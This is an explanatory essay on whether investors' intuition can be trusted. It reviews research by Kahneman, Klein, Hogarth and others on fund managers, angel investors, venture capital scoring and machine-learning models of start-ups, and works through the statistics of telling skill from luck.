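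People may fail to learn even when conditions look favourable. Collins describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 MBA students each made 20 offers for imaginary companies and saw the result every time. In the standard version of this problem, a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. A buyer who offers $60 therefore gets companies worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer, and loses an average of $15 on each purchase. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is $0. Only five students worked this out.

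Collins takes this to show that expertise may fail to develop even when the conditions for it exist, but it isn't clear that those conditions existed here. The feedback was quick, but a third of the purchases in the standard version make a profit, so a student could easily mistake a bad strategy for a good one that had been unlucky. The students also had only twenty attempts, which is very little practice.

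### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each one and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity.

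Kahneman and Klein explain that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition came from experience or from a shortcut, because both just come to mind. Confidence can also mislead, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together. Suppose two pieces of evidence about a start-up each have a correlation of 0.3 with success. If they are unrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.42 with success. If they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, their sum has a correlation of only 0.31 with success, so the second piece adds almost nothing. But the second pair is more consistent, and will probably make an investor more confident. This could happen when a pitch, a newspaper profile and a friend's recommendation all rely on what the founder said.

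Success can also produce confidence without skill. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that some leaders gain a reputation for great successes by taking risks that reasonable people would have refused. In hindsight, they and everyone else come to believe that their intuition is good.

Some experts do know their limits. Kahneman and Klein mention weather forecasters and engineers, who often decline to judge matters outside their speciality. These experts get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes, so the experts whose confidence is most trustworthy tend to be those whose accuracy is easiest to check anyway.

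### Kind and wicked learning environments

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrated this with a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for detecting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. His predictions kept coming true because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next.

Hogarth called such a learning environment "wicked", and one with plentiful, accurate feedback "kind". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more precise by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases they later judge. The two sets match except for random error in a kind environment, but differ systematically in a wicked one. The first two columns below follow the paper's example of a manager who hires people using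 a test, and the third applies the same problems to start-ups.

| Problem | Hiring | Investing in start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cases | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | The investor rarely follows the companies they turned down |
| A change in the candidates | The best graduates stop applying | A boom attracts a different kind of founder |
| Special treatment | Good mentors help the people who were hired | The investor's money and contacts help the companies they backed |
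| An irrelevant cue | The manager judges by appearance | The investor judges by charm, which may not predict success |

The missing cases are an example of selective labels, the problem that a judge sees outcomes only, or mainly, for the cases they accepted. An investor who dislikes quiet founders and never backs one will never find out whether the dislike is a mistake. The same can happen to an investor who starts with an open mind. Hogarth and colleagues cite the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never correct an unlucky first impression.

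More experience gradually overcomes random error, but it may not correct a systematic mismatch. So after twenty years in venture capital, an investor could hold the same mistaken beliefs more firmly than after five.

### The argument against investors' intuition

These findings suggest an argument against trusting investors' intuition:

1. Intuition is reliable only if people have learned it from feedback.
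2. Such learning requires valid cues and quick, clear feedback.
3. Investing offers weak cues and late feedback.
4. So investors' intuition is unreliable.

The first premise is roughly right, but the feedback need not come from investing. A former engineer who has managed dozens of programmers may be good at recognising a talented one, and could use that ability when judging a founder. People can also learn from others' experience. Researchers identified the signs that nurses were using to detect infection, then built a course to teach those signs to new nurses. But skill at one task can make people overconfident about another. Recognising a good company is different from recognising a good programmer, and the engineer has probably had much less feedback about companies.

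Validity is a matter of degree, but the second premise treats it as all or nothing. Even a weak cue may be worth a lot to an investor, since being modestly better at telling good bets from bad ones can turn a loss into a profit. But weak cues are hard to learn from experience. Suppose 15% of start-ups with some feature succeed, compared with 5% of those without it. An investor who backs 20 of each has about a one in five chance of seeing at least as many successes among those without the feature as among those with it. At four investments a year, the average for firms in the survey by Gompers and colleagues, making all 40 would take ten years, and the investor would then have to wait for the last results.

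Kahneman and Klein think that formulas have an advantage over intuition when cues are weak, but only where there are many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and stable conditions. Start-up investing often lacks all three, so an investor can be right to distrust their intuition and still have no well-tested formula to replace it.

The third premise is more plausible for some investments than for others. Kahneman and Klein argue that any valid public cue about a listed share would already have affected its price. Suppose everyone knows that company A has a 50% chance of being worth $200 a share next year, that company B has a 10% chance, and that each will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, A's shares will cost $100 and B's $20. An analyst who judges A the better company is correct but gains nothing, because both shares have an expected return multiple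 of 1. Kahneman and Klein accept that analysts may be skilled at judging a company's commercial prospects, but say that this skill doesn't extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced.

Recent evidence suggests that the predictable part of a fund manager's judgement is worth little. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) trained a model on the past behaviour of managers of US share funds from 1990 to 2023. The model correctly predicted 71% of their decisions to buy, sell or hold. The most predictable managers did worse than their peers and the least predictable did better, with a gap of 0.79% over the following year. What the less predictable managers did seems to have had some value, which is hard to reconcile with zero validity. But a trade can be unpredictable because it draws on new research rather than a good hunch, so the result doesn't show that intuition in particular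 has value.

Cues may stay useful for longer in private deals. A start-up negotiates its price with a few investors, without a public market to combine everyone's opinions. A good judge of companies might therefore profit from that skill, as long as rival investors haven't noticed the same strengths and bid up the price. This is the best theoretical case for gut feeling among angel investors, who back young companies with their own money. But feedback is still slow. The first news is often that another investor has bought in at a higher price, which may only mean that both investors liked the same pitch.

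Klein and Kahneman disagreed about how far to trust intuition in business decisions like these. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions have less than high validity but far more than stock picking, so executives should listen to their intuitions and then test them. Kahneman was warier, particularly about nearly unique decisions.

The argument therefore gives good reason not to trust an investor's intuition just because they are experienced or confident. Some of their judgement may still be useful, because they may get good feedback on some tasks and not others.

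### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Kahneman and Klein call such uneven ability "fractionated expertise", and professional fund managers are an unusually well-measured example. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examines 783 share portfolios, worth about $573 million on average, with 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales between 2000 and 2016. That is about 3,000 purchases per portfolio, including additions to existing holdings, so these managers had far more practice than any venture capitalist.

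The researchers compared each decision with a random alternative that was open to the manager on the same day. Instead of buying the chosen stock, the manager could have bought more of a random stock already in the portfolio. Instead of selling the chosen stock, they could have sold a random one. On average, this amounts to:

value of a purchase = return on the stock bought − average return on the stocks held

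value of a sale = average return on the stocks held − return on the stock sold

A sale has a negative value if the stock later does better than the stocks the manager kept. The table shows average values after one year, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The main estimate adjusts for common influences on returns, such as movements in the whole market.

| Method | Purchases | Sales |
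|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +1.16 (0.24) | −0.80 (0.20) |
| Compared with stocks of similar size, valuation and recent performance | +0.55 (0.24) | −0.49 (0.20) |
| Leaving out the smallest 5% of stocks | +0.46 (0.24) | −0.86 (0.21) |

The managers would have done better by selling randomly chosen stocks. Their skill at buying is less certain, because the estimate falls by half or more in the last two rows, to about twice its standard error. Clients had chosen many of these managers for their past returns, so the average manager is probably less skilled than these.

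Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers sell badly because they pay little attention to selling. One manager told them, "Selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." Managers were over 50% more likely to sell the stocks with the best and worst recent returns than those with middling returns, as though they only considered the holdings they noticed most. They showed no similar tendency when buying.

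The managers' sales did better on days when the company announced its earnings, which gave them a reason to think about the stock. The improvement was about 1.5 percentage points over the following year, though the standard error was 0.8. Their purchases were no better on those days. This suggests the managers could sell well when they tried, but the evidence is indirect, since an earnings report also contains new information.

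A lack of feedback on sales may explain why the habit lasts. A stock that a manager buys stays in the portfolio, where its performance is easy to see, but a stock they sell disappears from it. One manager reported deleting sold stocks from the entire list of companies under research. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues point out that standard performance reports also reveal bad purchases much better than bad sales. Venture capitalists similarly get little feedback on the start-ups they reject.

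The study doesn't separate intuition from analysis. Most of the managers combined analysis of company accounts with conversations and personal judgement, so their success at buying may owe a lot to research. The study does show that the same person can be skilled at one decision and worse than chance at another that looks almost identical.

### Simple rules under uncertainty

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many gut feelings follow simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the information, and that this can make them more accurate when the odds are unknown. Estimates from limited data contain errors, which is also why equal weights can beat fitted ones.

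His favourite example is how to divide money among investments. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for work on the best way to do this, but is said to have split his own retirement savings equally between shares and bonds. In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared an equal split with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven datasets, and none of the 14 was consistently better on new data. Dividing money among 25 assets by the standard method requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, while an equal split requires none. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat an equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

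An equal split has a similar appeal for a venture capitalist who can't tell which of their chosen companies will do best. But the study compared ways of dividing money among assets already chosen, so it doesn't help with choosing the companies. Those assets were mostly broad groups of shares, whose returns vary much less than those of single start-ups. Other researchers have found that optimisation does better with more sensible estimates of future returns than a few years of past data can provide.

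The success of a simple rule doesn't show that intuition works either. "Divide the money equally" is systematic analysis, however Markowitz arrived at it, because anyone can write it down and repeat it. Hogarth and colleagues say that successful rules of thumb exploit features of their environment, such as overlapping cues that can stand in for one another. An investor who relies on an unspoken rule can't check whether it suits the current market, or whether they are applying the same rule each time. In a study by Akepanidtaworn and colleagues, managers who needed cash tended to follow an unspoken rule, selling whichever holdings caught their attention. They would have done better to follow an explicit one and trim all their other holdings equally.

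### Delaying intuition

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman advised executives to "try to postpone intuition as much as possible". He warned, for example, that people who settle on an acquisition price too early will anchor on it. He also wanted people to write down their conclusions before a meeting, so that the first speaker doesn't influence everyone else.

The advice goes back to another of Kahneman's jobs in the Israeli army, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In 1955, the army asked him to improve its interview for new recruits. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which was almost useless for predicting how the recruit would perform. Kahneman chose six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each. He told the interviewers to score each trait from 1 to 5 before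 moving to the next, and to leave the overall prediction to a formula.

The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a final score from 1 to 5. Some months later, the army compared the scores for several hundred recruits with their commanding officers' evaluations. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum. The army then gave the two equal weight.

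Since the earlier intuitive impressions had been almost useless, the structured questions probably explain the improvement. But the evidence comes from comparing one procedure with its predecessor, not from a controlled experiment. The final score may also have been little more than an unconscious average of the six ratings, in which case it added almost nothing to them. A venture firm could try the same procedure by having each partner rate the founder, product and market separately before giving a gut score.

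Klein is less keen on holding intuition back, because he thinks methods for avoiding errors can also hinder insight. He also doubts that checklists help much in complex and ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to tell whether an item applies. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in these situations, since a list can at least restrain their overconfidence. The army's procedure partly addresses Klein's concern, because an interviewer who sensed something the six ratings had missed could still express it in the final score, which counted for half of the total.

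## How start-up investors' judgement compares with scorecards and models

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of patients, students, army recruits and listed shares. Tests of start-up investors have given less one-sided results, partly because a start-up's success is much harder to score than a student's grades.

### Angel investors and home runs

The best evidence for gut feeling comes from management professors Laura Huang and Jone Pearce, who studied experienced angel investors. Their LSE Business Review article *Gut feeling plays an important role in early-stage investors' decisions* (2016) describes angels who each put $10,000 to $20,000 into ventures seeking $250,000 to $2 million. The angels expected to lose money on most of these investments and hoped for an occasional "home run" that would return at least ten times the stake. They analysed the product and the market, but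 gave more weight to their gut feeling about the entrepreneur.

For *Managing the Unknowable* (2015), Huang and Pearce asked a separate group of angel investors to watch videos of pitches from three leading US technology competitions and say whether they would invest. They counted a company as successful if, four years later, it had been acquired, gone public or returned ten times the initial investment. The angels' assessments of the entrepreneurs predicted these successes.

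This design avoids two problems with ordinary investment records. The researchers could follow companies that the angels disliked as well as those they liked, so the data did not have selective labels. The angels also gave the companies no money or advice, so they can't have caused the companies' success. But entrepreneurs who impressed the angels on video may also have impressed investors whose money then helped them succeed.

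Huang told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that gut feeling helped angels identify only the rare big successes, not distinguish investments that would bring a return from those that wouldn't. This is possible if the traits that make a founder exceptional also make failure more likely. An angel who prefers such founders will be wrong more often, but can still earn more if the rare successes pay enough. But testing gut feeling against two outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will show a result by chance.

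The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of home runs than on the number of angels, because a hundred opinions about one video still concern only one company. Three competitions can't have included many home runs. Suppose 60 companies pitched and six became home runs. Even if the angels' ratings were worthless, at least five of those six would fall in the higher-rated half about one time in ten. The definition of success is also broad, since it seems to include any sale of the company, even at a disappointing price.

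LSE Business Review reports Huang and Pearce's conclusion that investments like these are no less accurate than investments in established businesses, where formal analysis plays a larger part. The video study doesn't test this, because it had no comparison group that chose by formula. Huang warned that gut feeling might hide bias, and advised new investors to look at all the data because they don't yet know how good their instincts are.

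### Giving investors a different form

Sun and Zheng (2024) compared intuitive and analytic judgement more directly, with a field experiment in a start-up competition. Two groups of judges received different forms, and neither group knew about the experiment. The researchers concluded that the intuitive judges cared more about the business plan and made better decisions when they balanced the plan against the quality of the team. One measure of a good decision was how much the company's sales later grew.

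The competition's organisers controlled who joined which group, so the split was not strictly random. Sun and Zheng adjusted for the judges' personal characteristics, but one of the forms could still have gone to better judges. Their finding about the business plan also looks fragile. When they recalculated it case by case, the extra weight that intuitive judges gave the plan varied around zero. The extra weight they gave the team was always positive, and statistically significant for start-ups with about an even chance of investment.

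An evaluation form can also make investors more consistent. *Asking Better Questions* (2024) reports an experiment in which investors around the world made 1,871 decisions about early-stage start-ups and eventually put $320,000 into 16 of them. To reduce the gap in funding between men and women, the researchers added prompts to the form so that investors would consider every venture's risks and rewards, and its progress during the evaluation period. Investors who used the new form assessed start-ups more consistently than those who used the old one.

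Greater consistency helps investors only if they look for roughly the right things, and the outcomes of 16 companies couldn't show whether these investors did.

### Scores from before the outcome was known

Some venture firms score companies before deciding whether to invest, so hindsight can't influence the scores. According to *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025), Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) found that at one successful venture capital firm, the scores companies received at the time of investment were unrelated to how they turned out.

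This may be a less damning result than it appears, because it covers only companies that the firm funded. They had all impressed the firm already, so their scores probably differed less than those of all the start-ups it had considered. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula gives its effect:

correlation among funded companies = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between scores and success among all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of the scores among funded companies divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve and the firm funds the top-scoring 5%, u is about 0.37. A correlation of 0.3 among all candidates shrinks to 0.12 among the funded ones. With 100 funded companies the standard error would be about 0.10, so a researcher could easily mistake a useful score for a useless one. The correlation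 would shrink less if the firm also chose companies for reasons the scores didn't reflect.

Jang and Kaplan avoided this problem by persuading a Chicago venture fund to share its records on both the companies it backed and those it declined. The fund looks for very young companies in the US Midwest. Between August 2015 and December 2021 it considered 8,815 deals, scored 366 of them in depth, and invested in 114. The researchers then used PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies, to see how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. The table leaves out companies the fund rejected because of their location.

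| Start-ups | Number | Raised at least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million | At least $50 million | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never scored | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 56% |
| Scored but declined | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| Funded | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 4% | 26% |

A random draw of 114 companies from the unscored group would have included about eight that raised $10 million, while the fund's portfolio included about 36. A draw of the same size from the companies the fund had scored and declined would have included about 17. The difference between the funded and declined companies is statistically significant at $10 million and $25 million, but not at $50 million, which only about five of the funded companies raised.

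The fund still missed many future $10 million companies. It scored and declined about as many as it funded, and it never scored some 350 others, most of which it couldn't have afforded.

### How much of this was selection skill?

The fund's companies might have done better because the fund helped them, rather than because it chose well. Jang and Kaplan think this is unlikely to explain much, because the fund took little part in running companies, its first investment averaged only $110,000, and most of the companies it scored and declined found venture capital elsewhere. But the fund did help its companies raise their next rounds of venture capital, which is the outcome the table measures. Comparing declined with unscored companies reduces this problem, because the fund invested in neither group.

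Some of the skill in that comparison may have belonged to other investors. About half of the companies that other venture firms referred to the fund went on to raise at least $1 million, compared with 28% of those the fund found itself. The fund scored 13.5% of the referred companies but only 2.7% of those it found. So it relied partly on other firms' opinions, which is sensible but not quite the same as judging a start-up well. The companies it funded still did better in most comparisons after Jang and Kaplan adjusted for where each deal came from.

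Fundraising is also an imperfect measure of success. If most venture capitalists like the same kind of founder, a fund with the same taste will seem good at picking companies that raise money, whether or not those companies are profitable. The last column of the table has a similar flaw, because it counts a company as unsuccessful if it found no buyer and had raised nothing since 2020, even if it was profitable and funded itself from sales.

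The fund's quickest judgements seem to have had some predictive value. Its staff recorded a main reason for passing over most of the companies they didn't score, and for 719 that reason was "uninteresting". About 61% of these were unsuccessful, compared with 51% of all the unscored companies, and relatively few raised large sums. This one-word verdict is about the closest thing to a record of gut feeling in the data, though it could also describe a company with an obvious weakness.

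This is only one firm, and it did well enough to raise a fourth fund in 2024. A less successful firm might not show this pattern.

### Which scores predicted success

The fund gave each of the scored companies marks for its team, its market, its product and its prospects for further funding or a sale. Each mark was the sum of several smaller ones. The team mark, for example, covered the number of founders, their skills and experience, their passion for the business and their advisers.

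The team score predicted whether a company would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. A higher product score predicted rounds of at least $10 million and $25 million, and a lower chance of failure. The market score predicted only rounds of at least $50 million, and only after Jang and Kaplan adjusted for industry and date. About nine of the scored companies raised that much, so the market result could easily be a fluke.

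Jang and Kaplan suggest that a founder's personal abilities matter most while the company is still developing its product. Once the product sells and the company needs money to grow, its operations become more standardised and the founder becomes easier to replace. Alternatively, early investors may simply like impressive founders, so that a good team raises its first million whatever its prospects.

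Companies that ranked in the top 40% for both product and market had nearly double the chance of raising $10 million and roughly triple the chance of raising $25 million. They did slightly better at raising large sums than the companies the fund had chosen. Also requiring a high team score didn't seem to help.

This is close to the comparison Meehl wanted, since the rule uses the fund's own scores and is compared with the fund's own decisions. But Jang and Kaplan tried four combinations of scores on the same companies and didn't test the best one on new companies. Some of the high-scoring companies were in the fund's portfolio, so they may have benefited from its help with raising money. The rule is worth testing on later deals, which would cost the fund almost nothing.

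### Davenport's "predictably bad" investments

A model can also compete with investors when it uses facts about companies instead of people's scores. The economist Diag Davenport collected data on 16,054 companies that had taken part in leading US start-up programmes. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) describes how he trained an algorithm on the companies' finances, missions, business models and founders' backgrounds to predict whether each company would go public, merge, find a buyer or reach a late funding round. According to CXO Advisory's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* (2022), Davenport counted a deal as early-stage if it took place within two years of the company finishing its programme.

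He concluded that about half of the investments were "predictably bad", meaning that their predicted return was lower than the return on readily available alternatives (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?*, 2022). Chicago Booth Review explains that he modelled portfolios in which shares or bonds replaced the weakest start-ups. By this estimate, investors lost about $900 million on $9 billion of investments, or 10%.

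An investment can be predictably bad in this sense and still make money, because the label depends on its expected return. That return is hard to estimate when it comes mostly from rare successes. Suppose listed shares would have turned each dollar into $1.50 over the same period. A start-up with a 2% chance of returning 50 times the money, and otherwise nothing, has an expected multiple of 1.0, so it is a bad investment. If the chance is 4%, the expected multiple is 2.0 and the investment is good. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm has to distinguish a success rate of four in 200 similar companies from one of eight in 200.

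### A model of French start-ups

Davenport's data include only companies that received investment, so they can't be used to find promising ones that investors ignored. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French government surveys and tax records on 121,936 new companies of every kind. They trained a model on those founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then tested it on 37,353 founded in 2010, of which only 120 (about 0.3%) had venture capital.

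The model used more than a hundred facts about each founder and company to predict revenue five years after founding. Lyonnet and Stern measured revenue on a logarithmic scale and gave companies that had closed a value of zero. They compared the 120 venture-backed companies with the 120 that the model ranked highest.

| Companies founded in 2010 | Average log revenue | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
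| All 37,353 | 2.43 | €10,000 |
| 120 with venture capital | 2.82 | €16,000 |
| 120 ranked highest by the model | 6.05 | €420,000 |

The last column converts each average back into euros. These figures are far below ordinary averages because closed companies sharply lower a logarithmic average. The ordinary average for all the companies was €160,000.

Investors chose better than average, or helped their companies do better, but the model's choices did much better still, with fewer failures and more very successful companies. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of the venture-backed companies with the worst predictions would have raised investors' average return multiple by 40%, and that putting the money into the 1% of all companies with the best predictions would have nearly tripled it.

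### Does a better ranking mean that investors made mistakes?

When a model ranks companies better than investors do, this is strong evidence of the investors' poor judgement only if both had comparable information and the same companies to choose from, and the model ranked companies by the outcome the investors sought. Davenport's study and the French one each meet some of these conditions.

The model shouldn't use facts that appeared after the investment. Jang and Kaplan object that PitchBook, Davenport's source, shows current information about a company, not what investors knew when they made the deal. Davenport's founder data included the number of board seats each founder held. A founder whose company does well may be invited to join other boards, so a profile updated later could partly reveal the result. Davenport says his predictions used information known at the time. But if the data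 included later facts, the model would seem to predict better than was possible at the time, and some of the investments that looked predictably bad would not have been predictable.

The French data are better in this respect, because founders answered the survey soon after registering their companies. Lyonnet and Stern also left out answers that an investor wouldn't normally have at a first look, such as those about bank loans. There is still a smaller risk that an investor's money may already have affected some of the answers, because the same survey asked whether a company had venture capital and how many people it employed.

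Investors also have information that the model lacks. Davenport reports that venture capitalists insist on being in the room to see the passion in a founder's eyes. If this information were valuable enough, companies that investors backed despite poor predictions would do better than predicted. In the French data, those companies tended to do badly, while venture-backed companies with good predictions tended to do well. This comparison is especially useful because all these companies had wanted and received venture capital. But it divides only 120 companies into five groups of about 24. A company developing a drug might also be worth a lot despite having no revenue after five years.

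Private information is a weaker justification for investors' decisions about the companies they missed. If an investor had turned one down because its founders were quarrelling, the quarrel should also have hurt its revenue. Yet as a group, the companies with the best predictions did very well, mostly without venture capitalists' money and advice.

A more serious problem is that many of those companies may never have asked for venture capital, and the French survey doesn't record which ones did. Lyonnet and Stern therefore limited the model to companies that resembled the venture-backed ones in various ways, such as having founders who expected the business to grow or who had struggled to find finance. The model's advantage shrank but didn't disappear. When its choices had to match the industries and locations of the venture-backed companies, the estimated gain in return multiples was 50%.

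Even a close match on paper can't show that a founder wanted to sell shares. More than half of the best-ranked companies in one of these restricted groups had borrowed from a bank in the company's name. The main obstacle their founders named most often was outside funding, which suggests that some would have welcomed an investor. But others may have been running solid businesses that could get bank loans, and had no reason to sell shares.

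The model and the investors may also have been selecting for different outcomes. A logarithmic scale favours avoiding failures, whereas a venture capitalist can do well from one huge success despite many failures. Ten companies with revenue of €400,000 each average 5.99 on this scale. Nine closed companies and one with revenue of €40 million average only 1.06, though their total revenue is ten times as high.

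Lyonnet and Stern anticipated this objection and tried other targets. The model's portfolios also had higher average revenue in ordinary euros than the investors' did, and a version trained to find companies in the top 5% by revenue still beat the investors. But when they trained the model to predict which companies would go public or find a buyer, it found only as many as the investors had. This is arguably the outcome closest to what investors are paid for, but investors also help to bring it about, so the tie may understate how well the model picked companies.

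Nobody can observe the return on an investment that didn't happen, so Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate it:

return multiple = share owned at exit × value per euro of revenue × revenue / amount invested

Suppose an investor puts in €100,000 and owns 5% of the company when its revenue is €2 million. If companies in that industry sell for three times their revenue, the estimated multiple is 0.05 × 3 × 2,000,000 / 100,000 = 3. The researchers knew the revenue, but they took the value per euro of revenue from company sales in the same industry in the United States, and the terms of the deal from other French investments.

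They found that the model's portfolio would keep its advantage unless the companies it picked had come with worse terms for investors than about 92% of French deals, or the companies investors actually backed had come with better terms than about 93% of them. So prices alone probably don't explain the gap. The comparison also assumes that a euro of revenue is worth much the same in any company in an industry, which is more worrying. Buyers pay more for fast-growing revenue, and venture capitalists say they look for growth. The assumption could therefore favour the model if it tends to pick steady businesses with good early sales.

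The finding that some venture-backed companies in France were predictably weak therefore seems fairly secure, at least when weakness is measured by revenue. The estimates of how much investors could have earned by investing elsewhere are much less secure.

### Do investors pay too much attention to founders?

Davenport, Jang and Kaplan, and Lyonnet and Stern all think that investors give too much weight to founders. The French data are the most detailed. The next table compares the founders of the 2010 companies.

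| Founders | All companies | With venture capital | Ranked highest by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

Differences like these don't prove that investors were wrong, since a trait may be associated with success. Lyonnet and Stern therefore made two predictions of whether each company would go public or find a buyer. The full prediction used everything they knew about the company, and the simple one used a single trait, such as the founder's education. They then estimated

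chance of venture capital = β₀ + β₁ × full prediction + β₂ × simple prediction

The full prediction already accounts for all the information the trait carries about success. If investors used the trait only to predict success, β₂ would be zero. A positive β₂ means that the trait is linked to funding more strongly than its predictive value explains.

By this measure, graduates of elite schools were about three times as likely to receive venture capital as their prospects justified. Founders in Paris were almost twice as likely, and people who had founded companies before were 1.5 times as likely. Men also had an unjustified advantage. The researchers found no such effect for age, nationality or having entrepreneurs in the family.

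Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to stereotypes with some truth in them. Elite graduates are overrepresented among the most successful founders, so investors think of them easily when imagining success and then overestimate any one graduate's chance of succeeding. People made a similar mistake about Julie's grades when they expected her early reading to predict more than it could.

Elite graduates may receive venture capital more often because they ask for it more often, a simpler explanation that involves no mistake by investors. Suppose 3% of them pitch to venture capitalists, compared with 1% of other founders with similar prospects, and investors fund a third of those who pitch from each group. Elite graduates would then be three times as likely to receive venture capital (1% compared with 0.33%), even though investors treated everyone who pitched alike. Lyonnet and Stern accept that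 some founders may not pitch, and suggest that this would be a rational response to whom investors usually back. They may be right, but their data can't separate the founders' choices from the investors'.

The Chicago fund's records largely avoid this difficulty, because they cover companies that were looking for money. The companies it funded differed from those it declined more on the team score than on any other, with the funded companies scoring higher, but the team score didn't predict large funding rounds. Jang and Kaplan infer that the fund gave the team too much weight. However, when they analysed all four scores together and adjusted for industry and date, the product score clearly predicted the fund's decisions and the team score no longer did. Any excess weight on the team was therefore probably modest.

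This conflicts with Huang and Pearce's finding that the angels they studied could recognise future home runs from their impressions of the entrepreneur. One of the results may be due to chance, since both depend on few large successes. An angel's overall impression may also capture something that a sum of marks for skills, experience and passion leaves out.

The two studies also define success differently, and this can matter a lot. The Chicago fund's best investment raised less than $1 million in venture capital before a buyer paid almost 70 times what the fund had put in. This one company accounts for about a quarter of the sum of the return multiples that Jang and Kaplan report for 89 investments. Huang and Pearce would have counted it as a home run, but it was one of the fund's disappointments when measured by the venture capital it raised.

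## How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

The average venture firm makes only about four investments a year. At that pace, a good investor's whole career may be too short to tell their skill from luck. The number of bets needed depends mainly on how much better the investor is than the benchmark.

### Counting hits

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects skill of a given size if the skill exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing one in five investors with that much skill. They also limit false alarms, usually with a two-sided 5% test. An investor with no skill then has about a 2.5% chance of seeming skilled and the same chance of seeming worse than random.

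Suppose 10% of start-ups succeed, but 20% of an investor's picks succeed in the long run. Call these rates p₀ and p₁. Over n independent bets, luck moves the observed hit rate around its true value p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To pass the test, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above the base rate:

pass mark = p₀ + 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the skilled investor to pass 80% of the time, the pass mark must also be 0.84 standard errors below their true hit rate:

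pass mark = p₁ − 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For hit rates of 10% and 20%, this is (0.924 / 0.1)², or about 86 bets.

| Investor's true hit rate | Bets | Years at ten a year | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 | 9 | 22 |
| 15% | 316 | 32 | 79 |
| 12% | about 1,850 | 185 | 463 |

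The investor must then wait for the last results. A real investor would need more bets, because bets that tend to succeed or fail together provide less information.

The formula is an approximation, because hits come in whole numbers. With 86 bets, the pass mark is 15 hits. An investor choosing at random passes about 2% of the time, and one with a 20% hit rate passes about 76% of the time.

Even a very profitable edge may take decades to confirm, so failing the test is only weak evidence that an investor lacks skill. An investor who makes four investments a year for ten years needs at least nine successes out of 40 to pass. Someone who doubles the base rate has only about a 41% chance of doing so.

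### Measuring returns

Fund managers can be judged on their returns as well as their hits. The usual measure is the information ratio, a manager's average excess return over a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return from year to year. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

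The average of T yearly excess returns has a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = average excess return / (standard deviation / √T) = information ratio × √T

Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, give the same relation for the Sharpe ratio, which measures excess return over a safe investment instead of a benchmark. The relation assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next, which they consider unrealistic, and it works poorly when a few extreme results dominate the average.

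A t of about 2 is the usual pass mark. With a ratio of 0.5, the expected t reaches 2 after 16 years. But by chance, the actual t falls below its expected value about half the time, so the power is only about 50%. For 80% power, the expected t has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, which takes (2.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 31 years.

| Yearly information ratio | Years for an expected t of 2 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
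| 0.25 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |

Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. It gives 12 times as many observations, but the monthly ratio is smaller by a factor of √12, so t stays the same.

### Ten months of stock picks by language models

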